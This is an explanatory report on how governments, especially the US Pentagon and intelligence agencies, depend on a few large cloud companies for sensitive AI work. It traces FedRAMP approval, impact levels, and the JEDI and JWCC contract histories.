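# Government dependence on a few large cloud companies for sensitive AI work

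## How governments run sensitive AI on commercial clouds

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and networking over a network from a company that owns the machines, and paying for what is used. Governments have used it for ordinary office work for more than a decade. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies now also use it for artificial intelligence, including some work on secret data. Their main suppliers are the American companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because each rents out computing from a worldwide network of very large data centres.

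AWS, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the worldwide cloud market in 2024, according to *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025), a study by the British defence institute RUSI with support from AWS. In the United Kingdom, the regulator Ofcom estimated that AWS and Microsoft together held 70 to 80 percent of the market in 2022, excluding finished software. The country's intelligence agencies and defence ministry have an AWS contract.

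### What a hyperscaler sells

In the most basic kind of cloud contract, called infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processors and disks, chooses the operating system and maintains everything that runs on it. With platform as a service, the cloud company runs the underlying system and the customer only builds an application on it. With software as a service, the customer just logs in to a finished product. A more finished product leaves the customer with less work, but the supplier makes more of the decisions. A company selling finished software has often built it on another company's cloud, and the buyer "won't get to choose the infrastructure," as a British official told Jarnecki.

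Governments mostly get large AI models as a managed service. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gives the main examples. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several companies, including Anthropic, and Microsoft's Azure cloud runs models from OpenAI. The host is the company whose machines run the model, and the developer is the company that trained it. Google is both for its Gemini models. The weights, the valuable file of numbers that makes up a trained model, stay on the host's machines, while the customer sends text in and gets text back. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone with suitable hardware can download the file and run it.

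### Why large models lead governments there

Large models run on specialised processors, mainly graphics chips (GPUs), which are scarce and expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed in 2024 that the United Kingdom spend more than £900 million on public computing for AI alone, a sum that Jarnecki thinks smaller countries would struggle to justify. Even the hyperscalers run short of them. According to Brackett, Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of the 2024 revenue of CoreWeave, a newer company that rents out AI machines.

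A government that owned the chips would also need a building with a great deal of electricity and cooling. It would need engineers who can split a job across thousands of processors, watch for errors and move the work when a part fails, and few ministries employ them.

A government could depend much less on large cloud companies if it accepted less capable models, fewer users and slower updates. Training a model takes enormous computing power, but running one takes far less, and some models run on small devices in the field. In January 2026, however, the Pentagon (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) set a formal target of having the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). An agency with its own machines could hardly meet that target unless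 developers delivered each new model to it directly, whereas a large cloud company often already has the model in its commercial service.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an analyst on a secret network pastes forty field reports into a window and asks for a two-page summary.

The window is an application owned by the ministry or a contractor. If it breaks, the analyst loses one tool, but other programs can still reach the model. Behind the application is usually a contractor's platform, which checks what the analyst has clearance to read, pulls in related documents and turns the question into a longer instruction for the model. Anthropic's Claude models entered the Pentagon's classified work this way, through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. If the contractor withdrew, the model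 would still work but would be much less useful, because it connects to the agency's own data through the platform.

The model's developer owns the weights and licenses their use. If the developer refuses to keep supplying an agency, it can withhold new versions immediately. The contract and who controls the machines determine whether the agency can keep running the copy it already has. If the model is open-weight, the agency can keep its copy.

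The host's model service takes the platform's instruction, checks that the account may use that model, passes the text to machines that hold the model's weights in memory, and returns the answer. The host decides which models the service lists. If it drops one, its customers must find that model on another cloud approved for data as sensitive as theirs.

The layer underneath is the control plane, which the host also owns. This software creates machines, connects them and controls who may do what. When it fails, machines already running may keep working for a while, but nobody can start a new one or change a permission, and users may be unable to log in. One control plane can manage many buildings, so a fault in it can affect many of them at once. Jarnecki lists a 2021 case in which a bug in the Google system that manages customers' configuration rules disrupted Google services around the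 world.

The host typically owns the chips, which it buys from Nvidia, though Google also designs some of its own. If a chip maker refused to supply the host, the effect would be gradual, because installed processors would keep working and the host would run short only when it wanted to expand or replace them. Jarnecki puts Nvidia's share of the world GPU market at around 92 percent in early 2025, but that figure seems to come from sales of add-in graphics cards and is at best a rough guide to the chips in data centres.

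The lowest layer is the building, with its power, cooling and cables, which the host owns or leases. A failure there disrupts service immediately, but only in that location. In February 2023 a cooling failure at a Microsoft site cut off workloads and data in the company's South East Asia region.

The analyst's agency may have a contract with only one of these owners. The Pentagon's network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), has a rule for this case in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). In the guide's example, company A's software runs on company B's cloud inside company C's data centre. All three must meet the requirements, and A is responsible for the whole because it holds the contract. If B loses its approval, A may lose its own.

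DISA also wants the Pentagon to hold the encryption keys to its stored data. This makes it harder for the host's staff to read the files, and it lets the Pentagon make them permanently unreadable by destroying the keys, without the host's cooperation. It doesn't keep the service running, because an agency that holds the only keys still needs someone's machines to decrypt and use the data.

### Regions, air gaps and impact levels

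A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as one location. Companies often set a minimum number of buildings and a minimum distance between them, so that one fire or flood does not disable them all.

A classified region is built for secret or top secret data. It is normally air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet or the supplier's ordinary network, so neither an outside intruder nor a company engineer can reach it directly from those networks. For secret data, DISA requires a closed environment with its own processing, storage and management, which users connect to through the Pentagon's secret network. The supplier's staff still operate the region, but they must be US citizens who are eligible for access to classified material. A June 2026 revision of DISA's guide tightened the vetting. According to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a compliance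 firm's commentary, the change covers anyone at the supplier with meaningful electronic access, at every level from IL4 to IL6.

Isolation slows the delivery of new AI models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the new 30-day target with the 18 months Microsoft took to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to its air-gapped top secret cloud. DISA also expects the hardware and software for secret data to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial product. This similarity makes the product worth having, but it also means that a flaw in the commercial design is likely to be in the classified copy.

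The Pentagon assigns each cloud an impact level (IL) based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. These levels build on FedRAMP, the government-wide programme that checks cloud services for unclassified federal use. There is no IL1 or IL3 because the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) dropped both when it first issued its cloud security guide, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported.

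| Level | Data it admits | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified data that needs little protection | May share machines with the general public |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy obliges agencies to protect | Strong separation by software |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | Physical separation from everyone outside the federal government |
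| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Dedicated machines in a closed environment, in buildings with approval for classified work |
| IL7 | In recent Pentagon usage, top secret and other highly sensitive data | No published rule in DISA's guide |

The impact levels in DISA's 2025 guide stop at IL6. Missions above secret fall under other policies, and the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds for that work. Yet on 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments", without defining IL7. DefenseScoop explained it as the most stringent level, for top secret, highly sensitive or critical national security information. That reading is sensible, but IL7 has no public rulebook like those for the other levels, so outsiders cannot check what a supplier must do to reach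 it.

### Lock-in, single points of failure and leverage

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost more than the customer would gain. The costs include rewriting software that relies on the host's managed services, moving the data, retraining staff and getting the new system approved. Jarnecki calls technical lock-in an often overstated worry and treats dependence as the serious one. But his definition of dependence includes lock-in, since it covers services with a prohibitive cost of change as well as those with few or no alternatives. He more usefully distinguishes dependence from concentration, which means giving most of the work to a few suppliers, even where others are available. An agency can concentrate its work without being dependent, and it can depend completely on a company that does a small fraction of its work.

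A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops everything that relies on it. Careful customers buy a backup, but a backup doesn't help in a common-cause failure, where one fault disables several systems meant to back each other up. In January 2023 a faulty update to Microsoft's wide-area network disrupted several Azure regions at once. A customer with its main system in one of those regions and its backup in another could have lost both.

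Leverage here means a supplier's power over which models run and on what terms. A host can decline to offer a model, a developer can forbid certain uses, and either can raise the price or stall. In a commercial case, Ofcom found that AWS delayed giving WarnerMedia's streaming service a place on Amazon's Fire TV device until WarnerMedia extended its cloud contract. Jarnecki looked for similar treatment of national governments and found no public evidence of it. But after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

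Dependence on a country is a different problem from dependence on a company, and it has different remedies. A European ministry that moves from AWS to Microsoft has changed its supplier but is still within reach of American law, and several European officials spoke to Jarnecki of "American CSPs" (cloud service providers) as a single dependence. The Pentagon depends on companies but not on a foreign country, since its suppliers answer to American courts and statutes. DISA requires Pentagon data to stay in facilities under exclusive US jurisdiction, to guard against seizure by foreign governments. An ally can keep its data on its own soil, but if an American company runs the machines, that company is still subject to American law.

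### The case for using hyperscalers

Government-run data centres have often been poorly maintained. A former official told Jarnecki that when the British government turned to the cloud in the early 2010s, it had more than 300 data centres, none with a register of software patches and some in disrepair. Two other former officials confirmed this, but Jarnecki's notes list both interviews under cloud companies, so they may not be neutral. The account is still plausible, because officials from Britain, Estonia, Finland and Ukraine all said that replacing old hardware loses out to other spending. A hyperscaler has to keep its machines current to stay in business, and it spreads the cost over all its customers.

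Size also helps with security. Attackers now exploit software flaws quickly. Google Cloud, which sells protection against such attacks, found that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had fallen from 32 days to five. A large company that controls its hardware and software from end to end can push a fix everywhere at once, and it sees attacks and breakdowns that an operator of a few thousand servers may never encounter. It can also afford to keep activity logs for a long time, which helps investigators trace old intrusions. One former British official said that hyperscalers sometimes keep them for ten years or more.

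The most persuasive evidence comes from Ukraine. Russian forces attacked Ukrainian data centres with missiles and malware from 2022, and the government moved registries and services to clouds inside and outside the country. The services kept running, and the digital minister at the time credited the migration. By contrast, ransomware disrupted services in Costa Rica in 2022 and Indonesia in 2024. It hit mainly old systems or private government clouds, and the World Bank linked the slow recovery to outdated technology.

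These cases set a low bar for hyperscalers, because the government systems used for comparison were neglected or under bombardment. Jarnecki could not determine whether clouds have more or fewer outages than well-maintained government systems, though the people he interviewed tended to think fewer. Some people in the private sector told him that much of the clouds' reliability comes from modern software design, which an agency can adopt without renting a cloud. Avoiding the cloud is harder for large AI models, because most ministries have no AI chips and would have to wait behind the hyperscalers to get them.

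## 2011 to 2026: how security approval shaped the market

Governments use hyperscalers partly because chips are scarce, but security approval is an older reason. In 2010 the White House budget office told federal agencies to move to cloud services where they could. A year later it set up FedRAMP, so that a service would go through one full security review instead of a new one at every agency. Agencies must use FedRAMP for their cloud services, except for private clouds that serve a single organisation inside federal buildings. In *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, nine agencies admitted using services without FedRAMP approval. Still, a company that lacks approval can sell very little to the federal government.

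### From baseline to approval

A review starts from a baseline, which is the list of safeguards (called controls) that a service must have. FedRAMP's baselines have been low, moderate and high, depending on how much harm a leak or failure would do. The high baseline is for systems whose failure could do severe or catastrophic harm, such as those used by police and emergency services. These baselines are separate from the Pentagon's impact levels.

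The company builds its service to the baseline, writes a security plan and hires an accredited outside firm to test the controls. It also needs a sponsor, an agency that wants the service enough to study the evidence and demand fixes. If the sponsor is satisfied, one of its officials signs an "authority to operate", accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. FedRAMP's office then checks the package and lists the service on its public Marketplace. During the continuous monitoring that follows, the company keeps scanning for weaknesses and reporting them, and the outside firm returns for regular checks.

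After one agency authorises a cloud service, others can save work by reading the same security package and signing their own authorisations without repeating the tests. GAO counted 1,478 authorisations at the 24 major agencies in April 2023, up from 390 in June 2017. FedRAMP had approved 300 services by April 2023, so each had about five authorisations on average.

The first approval is expensive. Eight companies gave GAO estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. One company's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its systems. The low estimates probably understate the full cost. Sponsoring agencies mostly estimated $69,000 to $400,000 per service. FedRAMP proposed a rule on reporting assessment costs but dropped it in February 2026, so better figures are unlikely soon.

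Approval was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) described its state in late 2024 as a crisis. Only a little more than 350 services had finished the process in 13 years. The final stage took over a year, sometimes nearly two, and a newcomer that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

Finding a sponsor was hard because the sponsoring agency had to spend its own money and staff time on a product it wasn't yet using, while every other agency could then benefit. For most of FedRAMP's life there was a second route, through a board of the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the programme. But that board chose candidates partly by how many agencies already used them. Companies that already had federal customers therefore had a large advantage on either route.

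### Inheritance

A software firm can skip much of this work by putting its product on an already approved cloud, because the product then inherits many of the cloud's security controls.

Suppose a company of thirty people sells a tool that summarises case files. If it ran the tool on its own servers, it would have to show an assessor how it guards the data centre, provides backup power, vets technicians and destroys old disks. On an approved cloud, the host has already shown all this, and the firm can cite the host's security package in its own security plan. GovDataHosting, which sells such hosting, tells customers to inherit the platform's controls and concentrate on their own application. Some controls are shared. For example, the host may supply encryption and activity logs, but the firm has to switch them on, decide who gets an account and patch its own code.

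For a firm that size, inheriting controls from a host may be the only affordable way to get approved. It also largely determines where the firm's software will run. The rules allow a host that isn't a hyperscaler, such as GovDataHosting, but a hyperscaler has more approved services to build on, and each one the firm uses leaves it fewer controls to implement itself. A hyperscaler also has the chips for AI work. The firm's finished security plan describes one host's login system, encryption and logs, so much of it would need redoing if the firm moved. An agency that buys from ten such firms may therefore depend on a single host.

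AI developers worth many billions of dollars also face pressure to rely on the large cloud companies. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon cleared Anthropic's Claude for FedRAMP High and for IL4 and IL5, the top grades for unclassified data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains and runs models on AWS, according to Brackett. When a developer supplies a model to the government through another company's cloud, approval works roughly as follows.

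1. The host already has a government region with a High approval, which covers the buildings, the chips, the network, the staff and the login system.
2. The host adds the model to its model service in that region. The reviewers can concentrate on what is new: whether prompts and answers stay inside the approved boundary, who can read the logs, and how a new version of the weights gets in.
3. For IL4 and IL5, the Pentagon applies its extra rules, chiefly on separation from other customers. A host that meets them for the region has done most of the work for the model too.

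The developer supplies the weights and documentation and doesn't need to own a data centre. To serve the same model from its own machines, it would have to take the whole baseline through review. Anthropic still could not inherit everything. It needed its own top secret facility clearance to support classified projects, and the vetting took 18 months. The Pentagon excluded Claude in 2026 despite these approvals.

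### The CIA's own route

FedRAMP covers only unclassified data, so the intelligence agencies made their own arrangements. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon alone a ten-year contract known as C2S (Commercial Cloud Services), reportedly worth $600 million. Amazon was to build and run a version of its commercial cloud for all the intelligence agencies to share, behind their own air gap. The agencies would get commercial technology without putting secrets on a commercial network, and could stop building so many separate systems. IBM, a losing bidder, challenged the award and eventually lost in court. For several years afterwards, Amazon was the only large cloud company with a working top secret cloud.

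In November 2020 the CIA awarded the successor contract, C2E (Commercial Cloud Enterprise), to five companies that were already very large: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. This ended its reliance on a single company. The five would compete for individual orders, because the CIA wanted competition on price and a wider choice of specialised services. Each company still had to build a classified region and get it accredited before it could take top secret work, which meant investing heavily before any orders were guaranteed.

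### When agencies already use the product

FedRAMP may also struggle to refuse a company that has enough government users. The best evidence is ProPublica's investigation of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its office software for sensitive government data. The reporters drew on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

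The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the product went to FedRAMP for final review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied these. Microsoft sent material that the reviewers considered incomplete, and the exchange continued for three years, with 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions. In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

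Meanwhile, more customers had started using GCC High. FedRAMP lets agencies use a service while it is under review, and other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met the standard. Microsoft also sold it to defence contractors, including Boeing. At a meeting in December 2023, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft against the reviewers.

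A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing two of the many services in the package and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. In its written summary, the team explained, "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H."

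Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", that it never received the team's harshest findings, and that it has since met the conditions. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, said there was no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". Kratos, the assessor Microsoft hired, stands by its recommendation. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company says the hire had nothing to do with the approval.

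GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP has strengthened its oversight since 2020 and that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. That is a narrower role than the White House described in 2024, when it wanted FedRAMP to be capable of rigorous reviews. It also leaves the judgment to agencies that often lack the staff to do such reviews.

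The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and none of this proves that it isn't. Microsoft's objection about the diagrams may also be fair, but the reviewers still listed existing use as a reason to approve. FedRAMP could have rejected a new product with the same gaps and no federal users without disrupting anyone.

### Reform, and who got in

Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The act replaced the old joint board with a new one and set up an advisory committee to suggest improvements. The changeover went badly at first because the old board's approval route closed before anything had replaced it. By late 2024, nearly 90 services were waiting.

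The larger change is FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025. A company now supplies machine-readable evidence, much of it from automatic checks, that it meets a set of "key security indicators", instead of writing hundreds of pages for reviewers. An outside assessor still examines the evidence, but the company doesn't need an agency sponsor. FedRAMP (2025) reported that 26 providers joined the first pilot, more than the old board had processed in its last four years. Thirteen had approval by the end of September 2025. Dropping the sponsor requirement visibly affected who applied, since the largest group of applicants sold compliance tools, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

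In August 2025, GSA estimated that authorisation time had fallen from over a year to about five weeks (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). That figure seems to cover only the review of a finished package, not the months a company needs to prepare one. FedRAMP has done this with roughly two dozen staff and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, according to ProPublica. Former staff called FedRAMP a rubber stamp. FedRAMP responds that it used to try to eliminate all risk and now tells agencies what the risks are.

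In August 2025, FedRAMP opened a faster approval route for AI chat assistants that federal employees would use routinely. A product needed demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers (FedRAMP, 2025). The supplier also had to keep customers' data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, and FedScoop reported that the search company Perplexity came second. The route helped these two AI companies sell under their own names, but its demand test favours products that officials already know, much as the old board's test did.

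In May 2026 FedRAMP replaced its grades with letters and began to call its approval a certification. The old grades were too easy to confuse with the Pentagon's impact levels, according to *FedRAMP 20x* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from a compliance-software firm that took part in the pilots.

| Class | Older name | Harm if the service fails | 20x route for new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | No set level; an entry-level listing | Open since 3 August 2026 |
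| B | Low | Limited | Open since 31 August 2026 |
| C | Moderate | Serious | Open since 31 August 2026 |
| D | High | Severe or catastrophic | Not open; pilot due in January 2027 |

By late November 2026, FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, up from just over 350 two years earlier. Only 37 had come through the newer 20x process. Most of the growth came from the older process, Rev5, after FedRAMP assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog and finished 131 reviews in fiscal 2025.

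Recent entrants to the market include the AI coding tools Cursor and Replit and many small firms. On 29 October 2026 Perplexity received the first Class C certification under the full 20x rules. It is harder to tell whether the newcomers are winning much business. In May 2026 FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* listing showed one authorisation and no reuse by other agencies, and in July FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse figures.

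Very few of the newcomers can be running on their own machines, because 20x was not designed for that. In its September 2026 proposal, *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, FedRAMP said that it had so far worked only on services hosted on infrastructure or platforms with Rev5 certification. It had "deprioritized" the "rare services" that operate their own. The compliance firm InfusionPoints, for instance, won its Class C certification with a platform built on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's regions for US government work. This was a sensible way to help the most applicants quickly, but it opened the market for software without much changing the market for hosting. Since November 2026, each Marketplace listing has named the outside services that a product relies on, so anyone can now check individual cases.

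FedRAMP plans to admit companies with their own infrastructure under its 2027 rules. To draft those rules, it proposed talking directly with certified providers that have at least 15 recorded agency uses and taking public comments from everyone else. It initially proposed that a Class D service on another company's cloud must use a Class D host. A later draft would also accept a Class C host, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a notice from another compliance firm. That would give smaller hosts a better chance at the most sensitive unclassified work.

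Timing may matter more than the wording. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and the work on Class D and self-hosted services will now run until at least that month. If that work is delayed again, the old route could close to new companies with their own data centres before the new one opens.

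## 2017 to 2026: from one supplier to four under JEDI and JWCC

FedRAMP approval also helped decide who could compete for the Pentagon's first department-wide cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on the contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and planned to choose one company. That company would host 80 percent of the department's existing applications, with data ranging from unclassified to top secret.

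JEDI was an "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contract, which sets the terms and a maximum value and lets the government place task orders as needs arise. The Pentagon was therefore not committed to spending the $10 billion maximum. The first term was two years, and the Pentagon could extend the contract in stages to ten.

### The case for one supplier

JEDI began in September 2017, when the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, ordered the department to adopt the cloud faster. The department already had more than 600 separate cloud projects, with little coordination between them. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Eric Bruggink (2019) traced how the officials in charge settled on one supplier. The notes of their first meeting record that the secretary and his deputy were afraid of lock-in, along with advice not to specify a single vendor because that would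 upset existing suppliers. By 6 November, eleven days before the Pentagon received industry's answers to its questions, a planning summary described a single award.

In July 2018 the contracting officer, the official legally responsible for the purchase, gave the formal reasons for using a single supplier, and security came up most. She wrote that protecting data is largely standard and automatic inside one cloud, but that staff have to configure a connection between two clouds by hand at both ends, and a mistake at either end can let an attacker in. She called these connections "seams" in a memo that GAO quoted in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018). She answered the objection that one cloud makes one large target by saying that a cloud consists of many private enclaves, like a honeycomb, so a single attack would not expose everything. That is a good answer for a break-in at one enclave, but a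 weaker one for a fault in the control plane, which all the enclaves share.

She also expected the department to struggle to pool data for AI if rival companies held it. Machine-learning systems are more useful when they can draw on data from many units at once.

Her remaining reasons were money and speed. With several suppliers, the Pentagon has to run a contest for each order and train people on every company's tools. A company that was sure of all the work could recover its investment in classified facilities over the whole contract, and might charge less. The deputy director of the Pentagon team that designed JEDI gave GAO another reason. He testified that securing one company's cloud would already take many of the department's experts, and said of securing several at once, "I just don't think we have the technical expertise to do that well."

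The Pentagon did plan some protections. If the winner cut its public prices, it had 45 days to match the cut for the Pentagon's unclassified services. Military work could make up no more than half the use of the winner's unclassified cloud, so that the company would have spare capacity in a war and enough commercial customers to keep it innovating. Bidders also had to quote fixed prices for a portability plan and a portability test, which would help the department prepare to move its systems elsewhere.

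### The case for several

Before it wrote the tender, the Pentagon asked industry for advice and received 64 responses, most of which recommended several suppliers. Microsoft warned of "a single point of failure" and argued that competition drives innovation. Google said the department must not become "beholden to monolithic solutions or single cloud providers". Oracle later argued that JEDI would lock the Pentagon into "legacy cloud for a decade or more", according to FedScoop's *Oracle's JEDI cloud contract protest denied*. AWS disagreed because it thought one supplier would make systems more consistent and easier to maintain.

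These positions matched the companies' interests. Fortune (2018) reported that rivals thought a single award would favour Amazon, which already had a $600 million CIA contract. Microsoft later bid for the whole of JEDI and won it.

The objection about lost competition was still strong. The Pentagon knew that cloud companies would invent new services during the ten years, so JEDI allowed the winner to add them to its catalogue. The winner could charge no more than the public price for unclassified services, but no rival could bid to supply them. If JEDI had survived, the new services would have included large language models, and most of the military would have found it easiest to buy whichever models the winner chose to list.

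The Pentagon's comparison of the options was poor. In April 2018 its cloud office scored four arrangements against eight objectives. It rated a single JEDI provider as meeting seven and partly meeting the eighth, and several providers as meeting four and partly meeting the rest. But the office had assumed that using several vendors would add complexity and cost, and that assumption largely determined the result. It also saw no disadvantage in a single provider, although lock-in had worried the department's two most senior officials from the start.

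The Pentagon's best argument for a single supplier was that it had too few cloud experts. The argument was specific, and the people making it knew their own department. But an employer can fix such a shortage in a few years, and the JEDI contract could have lasted ten years.

### Oracle's challenge

Under federal law, agencies should generally split contracts of this type among several companies, so the Pentagon had to meet two rules to choose just one. Under a procurement regulation, the contracting officer needed to find at least one of six conditions that rule out multiple awards. She found three: one supplier would offer better terms, several contracts would cost more to run than they were worth, and multiple awards would not be in the government's best interests. Under a 2008 statute, a single award above $112 million also required a senior official's written finding that one of four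 exceptions applied. Ellen Lord, the under secretary for acquisition, chose the exception for contracts that consist only of fixed-price orders for services whose prices are set in the contract.

The tender also had "gate" tests, which a bidder had to pass before the Pentagon would consider the rest of its bid. One required three or more data centres in the United States, at least 150 miles apart, offering services with FedRAMP Moderate approval. Oracle did not have that approval when bids were due. It alleged that only AWS and Microsoft did, and that the Pentagon knew this. Four companies bid anyway. Google had withdrawn in October 2018.

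Oracle first complained to GAO, which audits agencies and also hears contract disputes. GAO rejected the complaint in November 2018 and accepted both of the Pentagon's findings. Oracle then sued in the Court of Federal Claims. In July 2019 Judge Bruggink accepted the contracting officer's reasons but not Lord's, because a contract cannot already set prices for services that do not yet exist. He found it hard to read Lord's reasoning as more than "these are established fixed prices for specific services because we say they are".

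Oracle still lost, because Bruggink found that it would have failed the FedRAMP test in any version of the contract. He reasoned that the Pentagon would have kept the test, since more suppliers would mean more security concerns. Oracle argued on appeal that he was guessing about a contract the Pentagon had never designed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld him on both points in *Oracle America Inc. v. United States* (2020). Oracle had obtained FedRAMP approval by then, but the court considered only its position at the time of the protest. The Supreme Court declined the case on 4 October 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Oracle America Inc. v. United States*.

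Two courts found that the Pentagon lacked a valid legal basis for so large a single award, but they let the contract stand because the company that sued could not have won it. GAO and the courts considered only whether officials had reasonably concluded that one supplier was safer or cheaper than several, not whether they were right. They were reluctant to second-guess a defence department about its own security needs.

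Oracle also complained about conflicts of interest. One member of the Pentagon team had worked for AWS until 2016, argued in October 2017 for a single award, and later returned to AWS. The contracting officer investigated and concluded that neither he nor other officials with ties to AWS had tainted the competition. Both courts accepted her conclusion.

### Amazon's challenge and the end of JEDI

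By July 2019 only AWS and Microsoft were still competing for JEDI. That month President Trump, a frequent critic of Amazon, said he had heard "tremendous complaints" about the contract and promised "a very long look" at it (Superville and O'Brien, 2019, *Lawmakers to Trump*). The Pentagon chose Microsoft on 25 October. Amazon sued four weeks later, arguing that the Pentagon had misjudged the bids and that the president's bias had influenced the result.

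In February 2020 a judge ordered work on JEDI to stop while the case went on. The Pentagon reassessed the bids and chose Microsoft again in September, as GovCon Wire (2020) reported.

In 2020, the DoD Office of Inspector General published its *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement*, after interviewing more than 80 officials. The office called the single award lawful, citing the contracting officer's three conditions, which Bruggink had also accepted. But it did not compare the two companies' bids, so it took no position on whether Microsoft deserved to win, according to Breaking Defense. The office also could not settle the question of political pressure. In a passage quoted by AWSInsider (2020), it said it could not "definitively determine the full extent or nature" of contacts between administration officials and senior Pentagon staff.

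The Pentagon cancelled JEDI on 6 July 2021, nearly four years after Shanahan's memo. It said the long-delayed contract no longer met its needs. The acting chief information officer, John Sherman, said JEDI dated from a time when "the department's needs were different and our cloud conversancy less mature", in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio. The lawsuit surely mattered too, though no court ever decided its claim about Trump's influence. In January the Pentagon had warned Congress that it would drop JEDI if the court agreed to hear that claim, according to ETCentric's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI Contract, Reveals New Cloud Initiative*.

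JEDI's failure is weak evidence against using a single supplier, because that approach was never put into practice. It does show a practical drawback of awarding all the work to one company for ten years, since the loser then has a strong reason to sue. AWS conceded in 2017 that several awards might draw fewer protests.

### How JWCC works

JEDI's replacement is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In July 2021 the Pentagon believed that only Microsoft and AWS could meet its requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Looks to New Cloud Contract*. The Pentagon still looked for other suppliers, and that November it invited Google and Oracle to compete as well. It did not invite IBM, which had won a place on the CIA's C2E contract a year earlier.

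*Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor* (Demarest, 2022) reported that all four companies won JWCC contracts in December 2022. The contracts are separate but share a $9 billion ceiling and run until 2028, according to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*. A place on JWCC guarantees little revenue, because a company earns money only when it wins task orders.

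A military unit that needs a cloud service takes its requirements to DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, which helps it write them up and compare what the companies offer. The four companies can then compete for the order. This takes 45 working days on average, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026), a report from a military communications association's conference. The nine-week wait is a real drawback, and the contracting officer had predicted a similar one, but some of that time would go on paperwork even with a single supplier. By June 2026 DISA had placed more than 200 orders, and most of the work was at IL5 and IL6, the levels for sensitive unclassified and secret data.

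The Navy has found a way to skip some of the contests. In June 2026 its Neptune Cloud Management Office announced one large task order for each of the four companies, through which Navy and Marine Corps units can buy what they need. The office expects competition to lower prices and reduce reliance on any one network, and it expects bigger discounts because the companies reward large orders. These aims may conflict, because if discounts grow with volume, the company that already has most of the Navy's work can offer the best price for more.

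### How the money divided

Four companies can sell through JWCC, but AWS and Microsoft get most of the money. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract*, the Pentagon had obligated about $1 billion on JWCC orders by September 2026. AWS had $564 million (55 percent) and Microsoft had $291 million (28 percent). Google and Oracle shared the remaining 17 percent. The figures come from GovTribe, a company that tracks government contracts.

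John Hale, a senior DISA manager, gave a much higher total even though he was speaking earlier, before 2026. He said the Pentagon had awarded more than $3 billion in task orders, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*.

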